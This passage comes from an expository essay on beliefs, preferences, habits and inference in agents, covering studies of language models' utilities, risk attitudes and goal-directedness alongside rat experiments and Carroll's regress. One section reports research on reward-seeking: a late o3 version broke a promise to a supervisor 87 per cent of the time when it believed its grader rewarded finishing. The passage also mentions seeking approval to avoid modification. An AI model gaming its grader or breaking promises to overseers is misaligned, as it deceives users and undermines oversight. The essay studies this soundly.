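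Active inference, a framework from theoretical neurobiology, separates beliefs from preferences in a similar way. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock. The agent can go left, right, or down to a cue that indicates where the cheese is.

The agent's beliefs are a probability distribution over hidden facts, here the location of the cheese, and it updates them on what it observes. Its preferences are another distribution, over observations, which gives cheese a high probability and a shock a low one. For each sequence of actions, the agent estimates the expected free energy, which is lower when the predicted observations match the preferred ones and when the actions would reduce the agent's uncertainty. The agent then follows the sequence with the lowest value. Wilson and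 colleagues note that this rule includes maximising expected utility and adds a reason to explore.

If the agent starts out thinking the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, it does best to look at the cue first. An experimenter can change one component at a time. If she makes the agent nearly certain from the start that the cheese is on the left, it has little reason to visit the cue. If she leaves its original beliefs alone and makes it prefer the shock to the cheese, it will look at the cue and then enter the arm with the shock. The decision rule stays the same, so any odd behaviour must come from the agent's beliefs, its preferences or its model of the maze.

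Some theorists argue that agents that store preferences as probabilities have only expectations and no desires. Wilson and colleagues reply that such an agent uses its preference distribution and its belief distribution differently. If it gets a shock where it wanted to find cheese, it changes its belief about where the cheese is but still prefers cheese. Its preferences thus differ from its beliefs much as a person's intentions differ from their beliefs.

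### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so researchers have to infer one from its choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tried to do this for 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". A model read two descriptions and had to answer "A" or "B" to say which state it would prefer. Because models do not always give the same answer, the researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

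They then fitted a model of choice named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome x as varying randomly from one choice to the next, around an average μ(x) and with a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²])

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a difference of zero into 0.5 and a large positive difference into a probability close to 1. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the fraction is about 0.71, and x wins about 76 per cent of the time.

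Larger models fitted this scheme better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also included gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when its utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was compared with its utilities for wins by particular candidates.

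Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this if asked directly. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

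The forced choice hides one kind of incoherence. A model with no view about two outcomes still has to pick a letter, and a model that always picks "A" looks indifferent when researchers average over both orders of the outcomes, because it picks each outcome half the time.

### Choosing between portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) looked more closely at such biases, using a choice that economists understand well. They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios to choose between, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores the network gave each letter just before it answered. These scores determine how probable each letter is, so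 a single query showed both which portfolio the model preferred and how strongly. For the five proprietary models, they mostly had to repeat the question and count the answers.

They described each model's preferences with one formula:

utility = r − β(s² + r²)

where r is the expected return in per cent, s is the standard deviation, and β measures how strongly the model dislikes risk. Every model had a positive β, from 0.0031 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to 0.0114 for Ministral 3.

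Suppose one portfolio returns 5 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. With Qwen's β, their utilities are about 4.6 and 5.0, so the riskier portfolio ranks slightly higher. With Ministral's, they are about 3.6 and −3.0, so the safer one ranks much higher. A customer who delegated the choice without mentioning risk would get a different portfolio from each model.

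The models were highly coherent on the economic content of the choice. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Four models had transitive preferences in every triple that counted, and only Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86 per cent, fell below 95 per cent.

The models' choices were influenced by features that should not matter. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models put nearly all their probability on one of the letters. Before testing transitivity, Buchanan and Foster removed this bias by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. They argue that the bias matters only when the options are almost equally good. In those cases, though, the coherent ranking comes from the averaged results, and a single answer may not reflect it.

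Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both of the others also changed the odds between the original two. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition on menus of options that differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom about gambles. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1, where 1 means the odds did not change. So the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable, but their strength depended on which other options were available.

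Buchanan and Foster also trained the smaller Llama towards two levels of risk aversion that they had picked, and its later choices closely matched those targets. Developers can apparently replace a model's default attitude to risk if they dislike it.

### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treated a model's inconsistent answers as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption. They had seven open models compare every pair from a set of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording and the order of the options.

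Suppose a model picks A over B in 70 per cent of trials and B over C in 80 per cent. If the model has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every item, A must lie further above C than B does, so the model should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. This is called strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues found violations larger than this kind of noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations persisted when they looked only at trials with the same wording and order. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

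Voting theory offers a possible explanation for intransitive preferences in language models. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank three candidates as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each voter's preferences are transitive, yet two-thirds of all voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A language model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, so it might behave like such an electorate, following one ranking in one answer and another in the next.

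To test this idea, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, with an allowance for guessing. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, and the gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The effective number of rankings in the moral dilemmas ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For human answers to the same dilemmas, it was 2.6.

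The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows violations of strong stochastic transitivity, because it lets some outcomes be noisier than others. If A has the highest average utility but a very wide spread, it might be chosen over C only 75 per cent of the time, while B, with a lower average and a narrow spread, is chosen over C almost always. But the model cannot produce a cycle of majority choices like the one about the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Such cycles were probably easier to find in this study because its language models were fairly small and its items were much more alike than a pet parrot and a change in property law.

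The separate rankings may not correspond to anything inside the models. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had separate rankings, and have not checked the rankings against the models' activations or written reasoning. In the factual tasks, the extra rankings look more like confusion than rival values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one.

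### What a good fit is worth

A sceptic may object that fitting a utility function to an agent's choices proves little, because one can be fitted to almost any behaviour. The function can assign 1 to exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else, so even a stone maximises its utility by lying still. Some coherence is also automatic in real experiments. Buchanan and Foster point out that a model's ranking of the options within a single prompt has to be transitive, because the network gives each option a number.

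The objection is much weaker when the choices come from many separate prompts and the researchers have fixed the outcomes in advance. Choosing between each pair of three outcomes by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, whereas the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and the chance that coin tosses would match some ranking of all ten is about one in ten million. Researchers can also test the fitted utilities by using them to predict choices left out of the fit, and these predictions could be wrong.

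Utility functions sometimes fail to fit. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a person's tastes to six models and asked the most that person would pay for certain flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked what change in price would make the person indifferent between two offers. If the person would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, they should be indifferent when the first costs $50 more. The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed so persistently that no single utility function in dollars could reproduce them. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, but they show that a model can be much less coherent about how much options are worth than about how they rank.

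A better version of the sceptic's objection is that a model answering "Which would you prefer?" might be reporting how good most people consider each outcome, with no tendency to bring the better ones about. A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's comparisons of city populations. One could call that ranking a utility function, but the model was reporting sizes, and nobody would infer that it prefers Chicago to Denver. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes that predicted the fitted utilities from a model's activations, so the ranking does exist inside the network. But an accurate probe, whether for utility or for truth, does not establish that the model uses what the probe finds. A ranking counts as a preference only if it guides action beyond the questions that elicited it.

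### Whether fitted preferences motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the fitting for seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting political policies. The 28 sets of fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

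The models then did ordinary writing tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the resulting texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

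If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. Over 8,400 comparisons, they won 51.2 per cent of the time excluding ties, statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 human lives than when the competition had nothing at stake.

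The models could have written better. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the resulting texts 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 per cent. When the promised outcome was harmful, the texts won only 40.5 per cent of the time against texts written with no outcome promised. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference to the main result.

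This is strong evidence against reading the fitted utilities as general desires. It also weakens Mazeika and colleagues' result on open questions, since naming a painting to save is still a choice between outcomes, much like the forced choices. But Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and a preference could affect which action a model takes without affecting how well it writes.

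The models may also not have believed the promise. Under expected utility theory, extra effort is worth the increase it brings in the probability of the outcome, multiplied by the utility at stake. If a model gives no credence to the idea that a sponsor exists, that increase is zero, and even a very strong preference gives it no reason to try harder. The effect of harmful outcomes shows that the models reacted to the text of the promise, but this may be because developers train them to avoid harmful requests, whether or not they believe the harm is real.

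### Changing what a model believes about its graders

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a model's beliefs through training instead of asserting something in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test what a model has learned to aim for. In reinforcement learning, a language model's reward often comes from an automated grader. The model might learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

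Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models that the parties disagree. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and trained each model further on them. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer explicit loops. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, and never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply imitate them. Then both copies wrote code. Let R be the share of programs that use comprehensions. The measure is

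R (grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R (grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues report most results in log-odds, because a share already close to 0 or 100 per cent can move only slightly further in that direction.

The researchers gave the parties opposing preferences because instilling one belief at a time had failed. A model that learned only that the grader liked comprehensions might infer that users liked them too, and write them for the users' sake. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and switched to comprehensions.

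The experiment tests beliefs and preferences jointly, because neither produces an action without the other. If the model's code follows the grader's taste in both versions, the documents must have changed what the model believes, those beliefs must guide its code, and it must give the grader's wishes more weight than the users'. If the code stays the same, the model may care about both parties equally or about neither, the documents may not have convinced it, or it may not recall them while programming. Recall was low in some of the test environments.

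To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the extra training had not fully overcome this.

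They then applied the method to four stages in the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership. This suggests that the growth was not just a result of later versions absorbing the documents better, since that should have widened those gaps too.

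Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded.

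This is better evidence of a working preference than a ranking from forced choices, because the model was doing a task and nobody had asked what it preferred. But Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it only as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. The measure also detects only behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader. A model could earn just as much reward through habits that training has strengthened, without representing a grader at all.

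## Propensities: acting well from habit and learned policy

A language model that earns reward through habit, without representing its grader, succeeds in the same way as a woman who picks up her umbrella whenever she passes the stand. Taking the umbrella kept her dry on wet days, which strengthened her tendency to take it. Economists and computer scientists have proposed exact rules for how such tendencies grow.

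### Learning from payoffs and learning about other players

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, studied one of the simplest rules. A player has a propensity q, a positive number, for each of her strategies. If she plays strategy k and receives a payoff of x, then

new q(k) = old q(k) + x

and her other propensities stay the same. Her probability of playing k next time is q(k) divided by the sum of all her propensities.

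Suppose a player has two strategies, each with a propensity of 5, and earns 5 with the first. Its propensity rises to 10, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. If both propensities had been 50, the same payoff would have raised the probability only to 0.52. Learning is therefore fast at first and slower later, as psychologists have found in people and animals. The rule uses only the player's own payoffs, so she does not need to know the rules of the game, what the others want, or even that anyone else is playing.

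Roth and Erev compared simulated players of this kind with people in four countries. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If both care only about money and look ahead, the proposer demands nearly everything and the responder accepts. In the market game, up to nine buyers bid for one seller's object, and by similar reasoning the seller should get nearly everything. After ten rounds, people's bids in the market game were close to this prediction. In the ultimatum game, the most common demand was still half the money in the United States and Slovenia, and 60 per cent in Israel.

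The simulated players also reached the prediction quickly in the market game and stayed far from it in the ultimatum game. The rule suggests why. A responder offered 1 out of 10 earns 1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so her propensities hardly change. A proposer earns nothing when the responder rejects a greedy demand and a good deal when she accepts a modest one. Proposers therefore learn to be modest before responders learn to accept very little. Roth and Erev conclude only that a model without beliefs about other players predicts people's behaviour well, not that people have no such beliefs.

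A belief-based learner keeps track of what the other players have done, predicts what they will do next, and chooses the best response. Suppose a woman sells ice cream either in the square or on the beach, and so does a rival. Today both went to the square and she earned 2, but she would have earned 6 on the beach. Under Roth and Erev's rule, she becomes more likely to return to the square, because she earned something there. If she were a belief-based learner, she would raise her estimate of the chance that the rival goes to the square, which would make the beach more attractive to her.

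*Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) presents a model that contains both kinds of learning. The model also reinforces each strategy a player did not choose, by a weight δ times the payoff it would have brought. Leaving aside the model's discounting of the past, the square gains 2 and the beach gains 6δ. If δ is 0, only the chosen strategy gains, as in Roth and Erev's rule. If δ is 1, the strategies gain in proportion to their expected payoffs given beliefs based on past play. Camerer and Ho estimated δ at around 0.5 for human players, so the beach would gain 3.

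A player who reinforces whatever strategy would have worked can make the same choices as one who predicts her rival, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether a player has beliefs about the rival. We may be able to tell from how she responds to news. If she hears that the rival is ill at home, a player who predicts can revise her belief about where the rival will be and choose again before opening her stall, while a player who only reinforces strategies has to wait for new payoffs.

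### Model-free and model-based control

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, applies the same idea to sequences of actions. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards discounted. When the agent takes action a, receives a reward r and arrives in situation s′, it updates the number:

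new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount on future reward, and "max" selects the best action a′ available in the new situation. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between how well things went and how well the agent expected them to go. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) uses a closely related rule, SARSA, which replaces the best next action with the one the agent actually takes.

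An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q has a policy but no record of what its actions lead to, so computer scientists call it model-free. A model-based agent stores which situations follow which actions and what each outcome is worth, and it calculates an action's value by looking ahead. Once both have learned enough, they behave identically in a stable environment.

Psychologists separate them with the outcome-devaluation test. Suppose an agent can press a lever for a food pellet worth 10, or rest, which is worth 1. Let α be 0.5, and let nothing of value follow the pellet, so the term with γ is zero. For the model-free agent, the value of pressing starts at 0 and rises to 5 after one press, 7.5 after two and about 10 after ten. The model-based agent learns separately that pressing produces a pellet and that a pellet is worth 10. Both agents press the lever rather than rest.

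The experimenter now removes the lever, feeds the agents pellets, and makes them ill afterwards until a pellet is worth −5 to them. She brings back the lever but disconnects it, so that the agents cannot learn anything about spoiled pellets by pressing it. The model-based agent calculates that pressing leads to a pellet and hence to −5, so it rests. The model-free agent has not pressed since the pellets changed, so its stored value for pressing is still 10, and it presses. Because no pellet arrives, the value falls to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63, and the agent stops after the fourth press. If the lever had delivered spoiled pellets, the agent would have stopped after the second.

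The model-free agent cannot correct its stored value of 10 in advance. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that a stored value sums up all the reward that followed an action without recording where the reward came from, so nothing in the agent links the 10 to pellets.

### The experiments with rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether they pressed or not. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. When they tested the rats without giving any food, the first group pressed less. Since the two groups' aversions were similarly strong, a general effect of illness cannot explain the difference. The rats must have learned something about which food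 the lever produced.

Drummond and Niv report that rats with moderate training press much less after devaluation, while rats with extensive training keep pressing. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum makes extensively trained rats sensitive to devaluation again, and damage to the prelimbic cortex makes moderately trained rats lose their sensitivity. This is good evidence that rats have two mechanisms, since a single mechanism that weakened with practice would not explain why damage can restore sensitivity.

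Habitual responses can still differ from one stimulus to another. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press in response to each of two stimuli. After the experimenters devalued their food, the rats still chose the right lever for each stimulus and pressed it as often as rats whose food had not been devalued. They pressed less than those rats only when the experimenters delivered pellets again, much as the calculation above predicts.

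An animal can also use both kinds of control in a single sequence of actions. In an experiment by Bernard Balleine and colleagues, rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were no longer hungry, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Drummond and Niv suggest that looking ahead is more reliable for the action closer to the food.

Psychologists often describe such mixtures with a weight w between 0 and 1. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, one model of human choice gives weight w to the model-based value and 1 − w to the model-free one. If w is 0.5, the value of the lever after devaluation is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. This is still more than the value of resting, so the agent presses even though it gives half the weight to looking ahead. An agent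 that presses may therefore still have a model of its environment.

Habits may also be even simpler than Q-learning. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that a habit need not involve any representation of expected reward, so the usual pairing of habits with model-free learning needs revision. On their view, an overtrained rat might press a lever because it has done so many times before, without assigning a value to pressing.

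### Networks that look like planners

The two-step task tests for the same difference without devaluing any food. The agent first chooses left or right. Left leads to a blue room with a probability of, say, 0.7 and to a red room with a probability of 0.3, and right has the opposite probabilities. In either room, a further choice may bring a reward. Suppose the agent goes left, arrives in the red room, and finds a reward there. A model-free agent becomes more likely to go left again, because left preceded a reward. A model-based agent switches to right, because right leads to the red room more often.

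*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a neural network on a version of this task with a model-free algorithm, but the network's choices followed the model-based pattern. As the algorithm adjusted the network's weights over many rounds of practice, the network acquired its own way of learning from recent trials, different from the algorithm's. Knowing how developers trained a system is therefore not enough to determine whether it plans.

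The result also makes the behavioural test less convincing. An agent could make the same choices by following the rule "after a reward in the red room, go right", without representing where going right leads. Long practice on a single task could make that rule a habit. A devaluation test is harder to pass by habit, as long as the experimenter changes something that stayed the same during training.

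Later researchers gave the two-step task to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded that GPT-3 took a deliberate, model-based approach, and *CogBench* (2024) used the task to score how model-based various language models were. These scores have the same weakness because they come from choices alone.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) looks instead at what a system would need to perform the task as people are thought to, and applies this approach to Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. It lists three components: a mechanism that learns gradually from feedback, one that uses the probabilities of reaching each room, and a memory that connects the first choice to the final outcome. It cites evidence that people rely less on model-based strategies when another task occupies their working memory. Interfering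 with a component is a better test of how a system chooses than collecting another set of its choices.

Other researchers have looked for plans inside networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models settled on later outputs before producing the words in between, and two from 2025 that found similar planning in other kinds of network. So some networks do plan, even if their choices in the two-step task cannot show it.

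### Whether a good habit is rational

A rule is ecologically rational if it works well in the environment it is adapted to, even if no one can justify it by reasoning. The economist Vernon Smith contrasted this with constructivist rationality, in which an agent works out what to do from explicit models.

There is a good case for counting well-adapted propensities as rational. Drummond and Niv point out that actions become habits because they have repeatedly led to good results, and that model-free choices are optimal once the stored values have settled. Simple rules can also give the same answers as a full calculation. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list three conditions under which they do, including that each feature of the options matters more than all less important ones combined. Suppose a flat gets 4 points for being quiet, 2 for being near work and 1 for having a balcony. Someone who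 compares two flats only on the most important feature in which they differ will always pick the one with more points, without adding them up.

The argument against relying on habit is that a habit fits the environment in which the agent acquired it, and may persist when that environment changes. The overtrained rat still presses a lever for food that it has learned to avoid. If its aversion counts as an attitude, its pressing violates Pettit's attitude-to-action standard, even though its learning mechanism worked normally. Reward can also entrench a poor habit. In one version of Roth and Erev's model, a strategy disappears when its probability falls below 1 per cent. A player might therefore happen to repeat a strategy that brings a small reward until all the better ones have disappeared.

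A planner with an outdated map also goes wrong, so failing in a changed environment does not by itself make an agent irrational. When a planner learns that a road is blocked, it can recover by changing every route that uses that road, whereas a model-free agent has to try each of those routes again.

Propensities can contribute to belief-based rationality, but an agent with only propensities has no beliefs or preferences to check for consistency. We can assess only how well its actions suit its environment, which is a much weaker standard than those Pettit's robot meets.

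Debenham and Sierra, in *An agent supports constructivist and ecological rationality*, designed an agent that uses both approaches. In its constructivist mode, it chooses with explicit models and plans. In its ecological mode, it draws on a memory of past sequences of actions. For each sequence, the memory records the goal, the actions, the circumstances, and a rating of the outcome from −5 to +5. The authors suggest choosing sequence i with probability

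r(i)^c ÷ the sum of r(k)^c over all the sequences k

where r is the sequence's expected performance and c controls how much the agent explores. If two sequences have expected performances of 2 and 4, the better one has a probability of 0.67 when c is 1 and 0.8 when c is 2. With c at 1, this is Roth and Erev's choice rule with expected performance in place of propensity.

Retrieving a sequence that worked before, which Debenham and Sierra call ecological deliberation, is not reasoning in the sense used here. It is also more than a propensity, because the memory records what each sequence was for.

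Debenham and Sierra give the example of a person buying wine. She can study books of ratings and prices, or she can rely on a merchant who has served her well. If the merchant's recommendations are better than any choice she could work out from the books, it is rational for her to prefer them. The agent keeps track of which mode has produced better outcomes and comes to favour it. Debenham and Sierra present this as a design and report no trials, so it is unclear how well such an agent would notice that a trusted habit had stopped working.

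### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have recently tried to measure how goal-directed language models are. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a simple measure, which is how well one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues the goal as well as possible. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. However, a mouse with a fixed habit of turning left would also score high if the cheese were always on the left.

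Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise further problems. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its path through the maze fits all three goals. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Experiments can reduce this problem. Swapping the cheese for another piece, or feeding the mouse beforehand, distinguishes some of these goals, although no finite set of experiments distinguishes every possible one.

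Low scores are ambiguous too, because an agent may pursue a goal but lack the skill to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with what it could achieve if it fully used its own capabilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

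In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only imprecisely but as often as it likes. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 centimetres, and the model's skill at measuring would allow an average of 17. If its towers average 16, it scores 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's skills with separate, smaller tasks.

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and this usually led to worse towers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring it close to using its full capabilities. The two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

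The measure does not distinguish habits from plans. Everitt and colleagues also counted how often models measured a block when that was their only task. A high count could mean that a model was persistent and careful, but it could also mean that the model was stuck repeating the same output, as some of the weaker models were.

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internals of the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. In the behavioural tests, the model moved through small grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. Removing the door made the key useless, rather as spoiling the food makes it worthless, but the model still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. These results suggest a weak habit of collecting keys. The researchers suspect that the model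 learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. The maps were rough, but usually placed the goal near its true position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. These moves look like sensible actions based on false beliefs. But overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the reconstructed maps, perhaps because the researchers had reduced each blurred location to a single square.

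Other probes predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Before the reasoning, a probe also predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about a route, but the model may not use it. Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to move the goal or the agent on the model's map. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had decoded the map had no effect.

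## Inference: what makes a change of mind a piece of reasoning

If altering a network's map of its surroundings changes its next move, this shows that one of the network's states causes another. That alone does not make the step a piece of reasoning. *Responses* (Broome, 2016) describes someone who notices the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop. The new belief reminds this person of a forgotten building that stood there long ago. The belief about the sun causes a belief about the building, but nobody would infer one from the other.

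Beliefs can cause a new belief without any inference even when the new belief follows from them. The standard example comes from *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012). Someone wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. Suppose that on another morning the same two beliefs make her gloomy, and that gloom always makes her believe the streets are wet. The two beliefs have again caused the third, but this time she has not inferred it.

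### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why the problem remains even if the gloomy woman also believes that her two premises imply that the streets are wet.

In the dialogue, the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). He does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles asks him to accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true (C). The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write C down as another premise, and still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs him to accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true (D). Months later they have written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

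The Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles asks him to accept but never draws the conclusion. However many premises a thinker accepts, she still has to infer the conclusion from them, and she cannot do this just by accepting another premise.

Programmers face the same problem when they write a theorem prover, a program that derives formulas from other formulas. Suppose its database contains "it rained last night" and "if it rained last night, the streets are wet". Adding the sentence "if both of those are true, the streets are wet" only makes the database longer. The program needs a procedure for modus ponens, which looks for a pair of the form "p" and "if p then q" and adds "q". With this procedure, it can store many other rules as sentences and apply them.

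The prover avoids the regress, but it may still not be inferring anything, since a vending machine also has procedures that take it from one state to the next.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's answer is the taking condition. To infer, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. On the first morning the woman takes the rain as a reason to believe that the streets are wet, but on the gloomy morning she doesn't, and her mood causes her to change her mind.

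In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) bases the condition on the role that inference plays in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. When someone infers a conclusion, her premises become her reason for believing it. Others can then assess whether it is a good reason and hold her responsible for how well she reasons. Boghossian contrasts this with a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but his having fun is not his reason for believing that there is so much suffering.

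The taking condition threatens to bring back Carroll's regress in two places. First, if the woman has to infer that her premises support her conclusion, that inference requires a further taking. Boghossian replies that in basic cases she has a direct intuition that the conclusion follows. Second, even when she takes the premises to support the conclusion, she may seem to need another inference to draw it. Here Boghossian compares her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This intention guides his strokes without any reasoning in between.

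The comparison explains how a general attitude can guide a thinker without becoming another premise. But it also makes the attitude hard to tell apart from a well-trained disposition. Many inferences are so quick that people notice no such attitude, and Boghossian holds that in these cases the attitude is tacit, like knowing how to unlock a phone after months of use. He also points out, like Pettit before him, that a thinker can always put "so" or "therefore" before her conclusion, which seems to express that the premises support it.

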